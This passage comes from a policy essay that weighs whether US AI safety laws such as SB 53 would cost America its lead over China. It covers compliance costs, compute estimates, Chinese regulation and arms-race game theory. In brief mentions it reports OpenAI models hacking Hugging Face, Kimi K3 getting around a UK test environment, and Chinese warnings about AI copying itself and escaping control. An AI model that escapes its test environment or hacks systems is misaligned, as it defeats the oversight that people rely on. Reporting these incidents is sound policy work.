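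The measurements cover only models that companies have released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Anthropic did withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The gap between the two countries' best models could therefore be wider or narrower than the gap between their released ones. A rule that delays a release shortens the public lead but does not necessarily slow development.

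### What would compliance cost?

Lawyers, writers and safety testers can prepare most of the safety plans and incident reports that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require while engineers work on the next model. The blogger Scott Alexander made a rare attempt to put a price on it in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written in 2025. Alexander's calculation covers those two laws and a similar federal proposal, and goes like this:

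1. The United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China.
2. METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. A company might pay $25 million for the same work.
3. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add a thousandth or less.
4. People who work at AI companies told Alexander that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total of about 1 percent of training costs.
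5. The next round of demands, such as outside audits and tracking the location of chips, might add another 1 percent.
6. If costs rise by 2 percent, a company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large.

Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, the drop from 10 to 9.8 shortens the US lead by three to six days. The loss happens only once, because the ratio of computing power then stays at 9.8.

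The result is only as reliable as the 1 percent estimate, which came from informal conversations. It also depends on the training budget. Testing that costs $25 million adds 2.5 percent to the cost of a model that takes $1 billion to train, and it would add a larger percentage for a developer with a smaller budget. Alexander counts the full cost of safety work, but the leading companies were already doing much of it before any law required it, so the added cost for them should be lower.

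Expressing everything in dollars also leaves out delay. A two-week wait for test results costs a large company very little money, but it could shorten the lead by two weeks. And a company with plenty of money but not enough chips or electricity could pay for compliance without giving up any computing power.

### The advantage in computing power

Newer estimates support a large American advantage in computing power, though perhaps a little less than tenfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Freedom Frequency also puts the ratio at seven. At that ratio, a 2 percent cost increase would reduce the advantage from 7 to about 6.9.

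China would struggle to close this gap with its own chips, because Huawei produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) predicts that the data center will stay far behind until at least 2028.

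However, Chinese models are closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. If a tenfold advantage in computing power gave a lead of one to two years, as Alexander thinks, Chinese models should be 12 to 24 months behind, but most estimates put them two to nine months behind. Chinese developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways, such as copying American methods or renting chips abroad. A rule that reduces American companies' computing power by 2 percent could therefore shorten their lead by either more or less than a few days, depending on how much computing power still matters relative to these other factors.

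### How long would China need to catch up?

Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and a rule slows its developers by a fraction *s*, while Chinese developers keep their pace. After *t* months, American developers have made (1 − *s*)*t* months of progress at their old speed, and Chinese developers have made *t* months. The lead has shrunk to *L* − *st*, so it disappears after *L*/*s* months. The slowdowns in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real one.

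| Slowdown of American developers | Time until China draws level, from an 8-month lead | From a 3-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 800 months (about 67 years) | 300 months (25 years) |
| 10 percent | 80 months (nearly 7 years) | 30 months |
| 25 percent | 32 months | 12 months |
| Complete halt | 8 months | 3 months |

If the United States has a three-month lead, a 10 percent slowdown is a serious matter, because China would draw level in two and a half years. At 1 percent, China would need 25 years, and the slowdown would be irrelevant next to everything else that could happen in that time. Most of the disagreement about premise 3 should therefore be about whether a given rule would slow development by closer to 1 percent or 10 percent.

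Those percentages amount to short delays. By Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Claude Fable 5. A rule that added nine days to each such cycle would slow the company by about 10 percent, while a 1 percent slowdown would add less than a day. But the delays accumulate only if they hold up work on the next model. If engineers can start on it while lawyers and testers finish, every release comes out nine days later than it would have, and the public lead shrinks by nine days in total.

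### If Chinese developers learn from American models

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace whatever the Americans did. In practice, they learn from American work, partly through distillation.

If American progress slows, Chinese developers have less to learn from, so Chinese progress slows too. Let *k* be the share of Chinese progress that depends on American progress. If the United States has a lead of *L* months and slows by a fraction *s*, the lead shrinks by *s*(1 − *k*) months each month, and China catches up after *L*/(*s*(1 − *k*)) months. If half of Chinese progress depended on American progress, an eight-month lead would last 160 months instead of 80 under a 10 percent slowdown, and 16 months instead of 8 under a complete halt. If all of it did, China would never catch up, because its developers would only be copying American work and would slow down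 just as much.

Deregulation is less useful for the same reason. If a lighter rule lets American companies move faster, Chinese companies that copy them also speed up, and the lead grows by less than the Americans' extra speed. This depends on the copying continuing. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to cut off China's smuggled chips, rented chips and access to model outputs at the same time. The more they succeed, the smaller *k* becomes and the better the simple formula fits.

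A safety rule could change how much China copies. Alexander argues that it is too early to tell whether safety rules would shorten or lengthen the American lead. One reason is that SB 53 asks companies to disclose how they protect their models from theft. Another is that safety advocates want chips that governments can track, which would make smuggling harder. Both would help the United States, but the disclosure rule would help only modestly, because a company can describe weak security and still comply. Alexander adds that a small rule now might prevent an accident that would lead to a much harsher rule later. That is plausible, but nobody can say how likely it is.

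### If AI speeds up AI research

Time to parity is misleading if AI takes over AI research, because what matters then is who automates that research first. If American developers were 24 months away from automating their research and Chinese developers were eight months behind them, a 1 percent slowdown would delay the Americans by about a week. A 10 percent slowdown would delay them by 2.7 months, leaving them 5.3 months ahead. A 25 percent slowdown would erase the eight-month lead, even though the simple formula gives them 32 months before China draws level.

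With a three-month lead, a 10 percent slowdown would leave the Americans only about ten days ahead. Each day of lead would also matter more once research is automated. If progress became five times as fast, a lead of 5.3 months would equal more than two years of progress at today's speed, but the 2.7 months lost to the rule would equal more than a year. Someone who expects this soon has reason to worry about a slowdown that would otherwise seem small, but also has more reason to want safety rules, because the systems would be more dangerous and would improve faster than people could check them.

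As AI gets better, computing power may matter more than a head start. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States could slow down, give up some of its head start and win it back, because it has about nine times as much computing power as China. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and put more AI workers into its economy and armed forces.

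Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If the United States had nine times as much computing power as China, divided equally among four companies, each company would have little more than twice China's total, which is still an advantage but a much smaller one. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown. The argument for slowing down therefore relies on the chip controls working, as Anthropic's argument does.

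### Why the burden could be heavier

The industry's best reply to estimates like 1 percent is that laws add up. A company may cope easily with SB 53 and still struggle with dozens of laws that each define risk differently. Alexander considers a case in which the estimate is ten times too low and there are ten such burdens. Ten burdens of 10 percent each would double the cost of training and halve a tenfold advantage in computing power. If a tenfold advantage puts the United States one to two years ahead, halving it would shorten that lead by roughly four to seven months, which is most or all of the lead that has been measured.

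Alexander answers that selling chips to China would do more harm. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed exports of advanced chips. This is a fair criticism of people who oppose safety rules but support chip sales. But a doubling of training costs could still do harm, and the criticism doesn't apply to companies that oppose both safety rules and chip sales.

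Legal uncertainty may also cost more than paperwork. The people Alexander consulted thought the whole burden was about ten times the price of the tests. A company can budget for a report with a deadline more easily than for a law that forbids "unreasonable" risk, because it won't know what "unreasonable" means until a court decides. Its lawyers may delay a release for weeks to be safe. This is a stronger objection to SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act than to SB 53, whose maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

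Most regulation burdens small firms more than large ones, since both need lawyers but small firms have less revenue to pay for them. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, who generally favors regulation, gives the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering certain mortgages and credit lines.

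The frontier safety laws exempt most small developers, but other AI laws cover many more organizations. Alexander is far more worried about Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which requires yearly assessments from schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions. Some of them might give up on AI altogether. Alexander thinks China plans to accept somewhat weaker models and win by deploying them faster in factories, robots and weapons. If he is right, the most damaging American rules may be those that discourage ordinary organizations from using AI, and the damage would not show up in measurements of the gap between models.

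### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, long enough to look for some of the effects its opponents predicted. There is little public evidence on enforcement or on companies leaving California, so the most useful evidence is the record of new model releases.

That record shows no obvious slowdown. According to Raschka, San Francisco-based Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September. Fable 5.2 was out by early November and scored 174 on Epoch's index, a score that Bogaart and colleagues describe as higher than the earlier trend predicted. Progress might have been even faster without the law, but a large slowdown would be hard to reconcile with these results.

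Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap with open-weight models grew from about three months in October 2025 to four months in the first part of 2026 on Epoch's general index. AISI found that the gap narrowed in cybersecurity. Chip shortages, copying and the timing of individual releases can all move these figures by a month or two, so they can't show the effect of a disclosure law.

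The companies' behavior is more informative. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed an Illinois law stricter than SB 53, which they probably would not have done if SB 53 had set them back by months. They may have been trying to head off something worse, but Axios reported that they considered similar laws in several large states tolerable. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, so companies have no experience with it yet.

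The best evidence that safety measures can slow developers significantly is OpenAI's complaint about delays from the safeguards it introduced after the Hugging Face hack. SB 53 did not require those safeguards. A law that did could slow developers much more than current laws do, though it would add little delay for a company that would adopt the safeguards anyway.

### Abiri's case against deregulation

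In "Mutually Assured Deregulation," Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the China argument on its own terms. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers enough to matter, and that winning adds more security than a lightly regulated race takes away. Abiri argues that if each country drops its safeguards for fear of the other, both end up less safe.

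Abiri disputes the idea of a lasting lead, citing Stanford's AI Index. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though American companies had about ten times the computing power and attracted $109 billion in private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open publication, leaks, and researchers who take their knowledge to new jobs.

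The gap in test scores can shrink more than the American lead does, because old tests get too easy. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, allows for differences in difficulty by setting the best result of each era at 100 before comparing models. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics competitions in 2026, but CAISI still found it eight months behind overall. American companies have stayed some months ahead since February 2025, though they have had to regain the lead with each new model. Even a constant lead of a few months could be decisive if something important happens in that time.

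Abiri argues that good regulation can make companies faster. IBM reported that common standards for recording data's origins cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58 percent. A British program that lets financial companies test products under supervision shortened the wait for authorization by 40 percent, and companies that completed it raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Abiri also cites an analysis of 58 studies, which found that environmental rules generally encouraged innovation.

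Most of these examples prove less than Abiri wants. IBM adopted its standards as part of its own program, and a company may be more likely than a legislature to choose measures that save the company time. The British companies that completed the tests were probably already stronger than average. A duty to report incidents doesn't reward companies for inventing better models the way environmental rules reward them for inventing cleaner products.

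Abiri's example from medicine even supports the industry's fears. After Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviews in 1992 and passed further reforms, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. A well-funded regulator with fixed deadlines is clearly better than a slow one, but a 9.9-month review before each release would still be longer than the eight-month lead that CAISI measured. Abiri is more convincing on the narrower claim that the design of a rule matters more than whether there is one, and concedes that badly designed rules do harm. The burden of a drug-style licensing system therefore can't be used to estimate the lighter burden of a law like SB 53, or vice versa.

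### Bradford and the example of Europe

Europe is the industry's favorite example of how regulation hurts technology companies. In a 2024 article on which Abiri relies, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that Europe fell behind the United States mainly for other reasons. Its capital markets are shallow and divided by country, its bankruptcy laws punish failure, its immigration rules keep talent out, and its labor laws make it hard for companies to change course. Bradford accepts that privacy and other digital rules impose costs, especially on smaller firms, but considers their effect much less important than these conditions.

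Bradford also points out that some rules are meant to help new companies. The European Union's Digital Markets Act restrains the largest platforms so that others can compete with them, and that competition may lead to a greater variety of inventions.

Bradford's argument is a good answer to the claim that regulation left Europe far behind in technology. The United States has plenty of capital, foreign researchers and computing power, and a safety law would not take away any of them. But Bradford is comparing whole economies over many years. A rule could have a trivial effect on that scale and still delay a model by two months, which would matter a great deal to a country that is three months ahead. Regulation could also do damage even if other causes matter more, particularly if it adds to their effects. And we can't learn much from privacy and competition laws about the burden of testing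 a frontier model for its ability to help build a weapon.

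## Is China racing without rules of its own?

China regulates AI heavily. Companies there need the government's approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, which no American state requires. But most of China's binding rules concern the content that AI produces, while its rules on dangerous abilities are newer, vaguer and harder to enforce. The China argument assumes that Chinese developers face no delays of their own, because an American rule would not bind them and Beijing would not write a similar one. If they did face delays, a slowdown in the United States would matter less.

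### What Chinese law requires

The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has made companies register recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion since March 2022. Since August 2023, it has also made companies register generative AI services that could do the same and pass a security assessment. In practice, these requirements cover every major chatbot open to the public. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

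A technical standard from February 2024 lists the 31 risks the assessment covers, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

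The same standard advises companies to be careful with AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. It sets no pass mark for any of these dangers.

Since September 2025, companies must also label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. The regulator enforces its content rules vigorously. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. The campaign's targets included unregistered services and tools for faking faces and voices.

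China's rules on dangerous AI abilities are catching up. In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must be able to detect, block and recover from agents' improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Three months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese developers have the same problem as American ones.

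China has no general AI law, although the government has been working on one since 2023. On November 3, 2026, its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. How much these rules would slow developers depends on details the agency has not settled yet.

The fourth premise of the China argument is therefore partly right. Unlike SB 53, none of these rules requires a developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer can train a model and use it internally without passing the assessment. Chinese rules delay some releases but probably add little to *c*, the term for the delay in Chinese development in the formula for the remaining lead.

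Still, Chinese developers have narrowed the gap with American ones since 2023 under a system that requires approval before release. This is evidence against Sam Altman's suggestion to the Senate in 2025 that such a requirement would be ruinous. Approval did contribute to delays. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, partly because the rules were still unfinished. The comparison has limits, because a company can fix forbidden political answers with filters, whereas testing whether a model could help build a weapon may take much longer.

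### The case that China is not racing

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument that often comes up in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds AI that escapes control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't. Thompson found that people in the AI industry often admitted they were not China experts and then defended a strategy that depends on knowing what China will do.

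*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* disputes the claim that China is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or outperform people at most mental tasks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote the article for The Wire China in 2025. Many American developers expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human.

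Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government was focusing on getting businesses to use AI so that the economy would rely less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, whereas a US congressional commission had recommended an American one in 2024, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

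Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes this conclusion and largely agrees with it. It adds that neither the US nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race.

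Official targets support this account. A plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025 aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Some Chinese thinkers also doubt that the American approach will work. The political economist Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst. If China's government agreed, it would have little reason to copy American spending on AI.

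### Evidence that China wants to lead

China's ambition to lead in AI is real and predates ChatGPT. The security company Recorded Future (2025) interprets the 2017 plan's goal of leading by 2030 as covering widespread adoption as well as the best models. Abiri recounts that in October 2018, Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". In January 2025, the state-owned Bank of China promised the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in financing over five years.

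Company founders are more explicit about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in a 2024 interview that the company's destination was AGI. Alibaba co-founder and chief executive Eddie Wu made AGI the company's main objective in early 2025 and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal that September. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

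Chinese writers also use the language of a race. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, the commentator Zhou Li (2026) described an escalating "model race" and a narrowing gap with the United States. Zhou was proud of the Chinese models' test scores, but gave equal attention to energy supply and the low price of Chinese AI.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore stronger about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. A private company can pursue AGI without a state project, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. If Zhipu built a self-improving model, Washington would not care much that no official plan had called for it. The article also dates from 2025, before these latest statements.

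Competition in applications and a race to superintelligence would look different in practice.

| Sign | Competition in applications | Race to superintelligence | China in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official targets | Share of businesses and people using AI | A date or budget for AGI | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 |
| Computing power | Spread across many uses | Concentrated in a few huge training projects, whatever the cost | Government has held back imports of approved American chips |
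| Openness | Companies publish models for others to build on | Secrecy about models and methods | Leading developers publish their weights |
| AI that improves AI | One use among many | The top priority | Some company leaders discuss it openly |

Beijing held back most of the H200 chips that Washington had approved, which is the most telling sign of China's plans. That choice makes sense for a country preparing for decades of competition, whereas a government that expected superintelligence within two years and wanted to build it first would take every advanced chip it could get.

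The open release of Chinese models is weaker evidence that China is not racing to superintelligence, because a company that is behind has commercial reasons to give its models away and might stop once it caught up. If Moonshot and DeepSeek began to keep their best models secret, or the government took over their computing power, the case that China is racing would be much stronger.

Unlike a race, AI competition has no finish line, as a critique in Lawfare points out. If the contest is over how widely each country uses AI, an American rule that delays one model by a few weeks makes little difference. The delay could be decisive only if the first country to reach a particular breakthrough gained a permanent advantage.

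### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have been writing about AI escaping human control since at least 2024. That September, in a safety framework released under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, experts wrote that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reported. Both versions are guidance and carry no penalties. In July 2026, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

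The starkest warning came on November 16, 2026, in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, signed Qing Yuan (2026), stated that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals humans did not intend and even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27 in an extract, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

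jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But jacquesthibs cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence.

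The rest of the article supports that caution. The warning takes up one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. Qing did not propose slowing down, wanted to leave industry room to experiment, and criticized unilateral export controls. Qing suggested that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That is a modest program for someone who thinks human survival may be at stake, though Qing defended it as a way to build trust while rival powers can't agree on more.

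Other officials worry more about social order. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026), the essay put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations, and did not mention human extinction. Chen listed six main risks, including one to the political regime. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) notes that Beijing at the same time dismissed American appeals for a slowdown.

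Loss of control also gives Chinese commentators a convenient way to criticize the United States. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a comment on *Qiushi*'s website, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), treated the incident as proof that America pays too little attention to safety. Zhong wrote that the answer was to govern AI faster, not to refuse to develop it.

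### How far official texts reveal intentions

The 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in July 2025, calls for risk assessments, testing, emergency response and different levels of control for different risks. It mentions "controllability" but never AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. The regulator's framework had described these dangers ten months earlier, so someone who read only the plan might wrongly conclude that Chinese officials had not considered them.

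The likely reason is the audience. China released the plan at an international conference, and much of it offers developing countries infrastructure, training and access to technology. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party members, who are supposed to take its articles seriously, but it also publishes ideas that never become policy. If China had a private plan to build superintelligence, it probably wouldn't appear in either.

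Choices that require a sacrifice are better evidence of Beijing's intentions. Beijing has delayed chatbots to control political speech, which shows that it will accept slower releases for a goal it cares about. It has not yet imposed a comparable delay over biological weapons or loss of control. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. China's short account of the meeting gives little more detail, according to jacquesthibs. A shared test that could delay a Chinese model would be better evidence than another essay.

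### Would Chinese dominance be worse than an AI catastrophe?

Even if China is racing, the argument against American rules still depends on its fifth premise, that losing the lead would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. Marc Andreessen bluntly called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes the fear that a decisive Chinese advantage would end American economic and military dominance and perhaps Western liberal democracy.

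Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case for this view in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its main steps were these:

1. AI will soon do AI research itself, so a lead of only months could become decisive.
2. The first country to have superintelligence could defeat its rivals' armed forces, including their nuclear deterrents.
3. A dictatorship with that power might never fall.
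4. A country with a healthy lead can spend part of it on making AI safe.
5. Once the United States was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules.

The fourth step is the most important because it gives even people who fear an accident more than China a reason to value the lead. It is also Anthropic's argument for chip controls.

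Rendall and colleagues reply that racing creates three dangers. First, the United States might lose the race it helped to start. Second, China might go to war before it fell hopelessly behind, most likely over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues concede that a deliberate attack between nuclear powers is doubtful, especially while leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. Third, both countries might neglect safety, and humanity might lose control of what they built.

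They also doubt that the last step of Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China might not accept the deal, a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator inside the United States, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in the safety rules that the lead is supposed to make possible.

An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten Americans and Chinese alike, whoever built it. Chinese dominance would be terrible for many people, but most of them would survive it, and later generations might recover their freedom. Aschenbrenner counters that AI surveillance could make a dictatorship permanent. That possibility makes dominance much worse than an ordinary defeat, though probably still better than extinction.

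The two harms also depend on some of the same assumptions. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), the people who expect one country to dominate and the people who expect extinction largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree on whether anyone could control it. Someone who assumes that AI will be powerful enough to overturn the nuclear balance can't judge the risk of losing control as if AI were ordinary software. If AI is less powerful than that, both harms shrink, and a country that falls behind mainly loses money and influence.

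Probabilities matter as much as the size of the harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first and China has a 20 percent chance. An American system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a Chinese one 8 percent, so the total risk of catastrophe is 5.6 percent. If a rule cut the American system's risk to 4 percent but raised China's chance of being first to 25 percent, the total risk would fall to 5 percent, though Chinese dominance would become somewhat more likely. If the rule instead raised China's chance to 40 percent, the total risk would stay at 5.6 percent.

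This calculation supports the China argument against a rule that would give away much of the lead, but not against one that barely affects it. A duty to publish safety plans, for example, is unlikely to double China's chances. The result also depends on how careful Chinese developers are. If their systems were as safe as American ones, losing the lead would not increase the risk of an accident, and fear of dominance would be the only remaining reason to protect it. Stricter Chinese rules on dangerous abilities would therefore weaken the fifth premise as well as the fourth.

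Aschenbrenner's reasoning allows for safety rules, since the point of having a lead is to use some of it to slow down. The disagreement is about when to do that. Aschenbrenner wanted to save most of the lead for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI starts improving itself, and a rule that slows developers a lot might use it up too early. But a country that has never made its developers slow down may find it hard to start then.

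### Could talk of a race start one?

If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American policy could lead it to start. Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold. William Matthews, a researcher on China, similarly advised Washington in July 2026 not to encourage Beijing to see the competition as an existential struggle.

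In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman compare the pursuit of superintelligence to a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose each government values mutual restraint at 10, racing against a restrained rival at 7, a race between both at 4, and holding back while the other races at 0. A government should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. If American speeches and crash programs lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of American restraint from 70 to 50 percent, China would start racing even though its goals had not changed.

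Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence implies a different game. If winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, say 12 instead of 7, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Trust then makes no difference, and only an agreement that each side can verify and enforce would help. Governments may not know which game they are playing, because nobody knows whether the winner could control the superintelligence it built.

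There is little evidence so far that American talk of a race has set off a Chinese one. China set its goal of leading in AI by 2030 before most of that talk. American companies and politicians have constantly described a race since 2024, but Beijing has announced no crash program for superintelligence. American models may influence Beijing more than American speeches do. Chen's essay named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, which would give a security ministry that fears such models a reason to want its own.

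The same process could also encourage restraint, because a binding American safety rule would give Chinese officials some evidence that the United States was willing to accept limits. When American officials reject a rule because China might race, they give Chinese officials a reason to reject one too.

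## How do company interests and the security frame reinforce each other?

Several premises of the China argument are only partly true, yet American companies and officials have repeated it for years. A theory from international relations helps explain how such arguments take hold. In their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde asked why people treat some problems as security matters and leave others, which may do as much harm, to ordinary politics. They concluded that an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as one and the audience whose support they need agrees. They called this process securitization.

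### How well securitization fits AI

In their account, securitization has three steps:

1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something of great value, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival.
2. An audience whose consent matters, such as a legislature or the public, accepts the claim.
3. The audience then tolerates exceptional measures that it would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or limits on civil rights.

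A speaker who completes only the first step has tried to securitize the issue but hasn't succeeded. A government can complete all three steps for a real threat, such as an approaching army, or for an imaginary conspiracy, so calling AI policy securitized does not refute the China argument.

The security frame has only partly shaped American AI policy. Lehane, Cruz and Trump have all presented Chinese leadership in AI as a grave danger, and the executive branch has made policy on that basis. But the Senate did not accept the danger as a reason to suspend state laws, and most voters tell pollsters they prefer safety rules to faster development.

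The third step fits AI badly. Emergencies usually give a government more power over companies. In 1942, for example, the US government made carmakers stop building civilian cars and switch to war production. People who use the China argument mostly ask the government to do less, so the exceptional measure is often the absence of rules. The 2025 moratorium was exceptional in this sense, because Congress normally writes a federal rule when it overrides state ones.

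This difference affects who has a reason to exaggerate the threat. Carmakers that lose their customers in an emergency have good reason to ask whether it is real. An AI developer has no such reason if the threat from China helps it avoid a state law, even though it knows more than almost anyone about the size of the American lead.

The security frame, the habit of treating AI policy first as a matter of national security and rivalry between states, also changes what needs protecting. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the administration treats technological primacy itself as a national-security imperative, which lets it oppose any slowing of American AI as strategically dangerous. If the American lead is what needs protecting, officials can reject a rule because it would shorten that lead by a week, without examining the fifth premise, that the loss would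 be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

### The argument before 2024

Technology companies were warning about China years before any state proposed a frontier safety law. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that favors stronger regulation of large technology companies, begins its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* with a November 2017 speech by Eric Schmidt. Schmidt predicted that China would catch up in AI by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. His forecast for 2025 was wrong, since the best Chinese models were still some months behind American ones.

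When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a news photographer captured his notes. In case someone asked about breaking up Facebook, the notes included the reply that a breakup "strengthens Chinese companies", as the AI Now Institute recounts. Zuckerberg also warned about Chinese competitors when discussing an unrelated proposal, consent rules for facial recognition.

In May 2019, Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people worried about the power of American technology companies should remember that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". The Chinese government did not break up its largest companies, but it soon began enforcing antitrust law against them and fined Alibaba and Tencent. Companies had similarly suggested that Chinese rivals could use personal data freely, while Beijing was adding to its data protection laws. The claim that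 China leaves its own industry alone was therefore doubtful well before anyone applied it to frontier AI.

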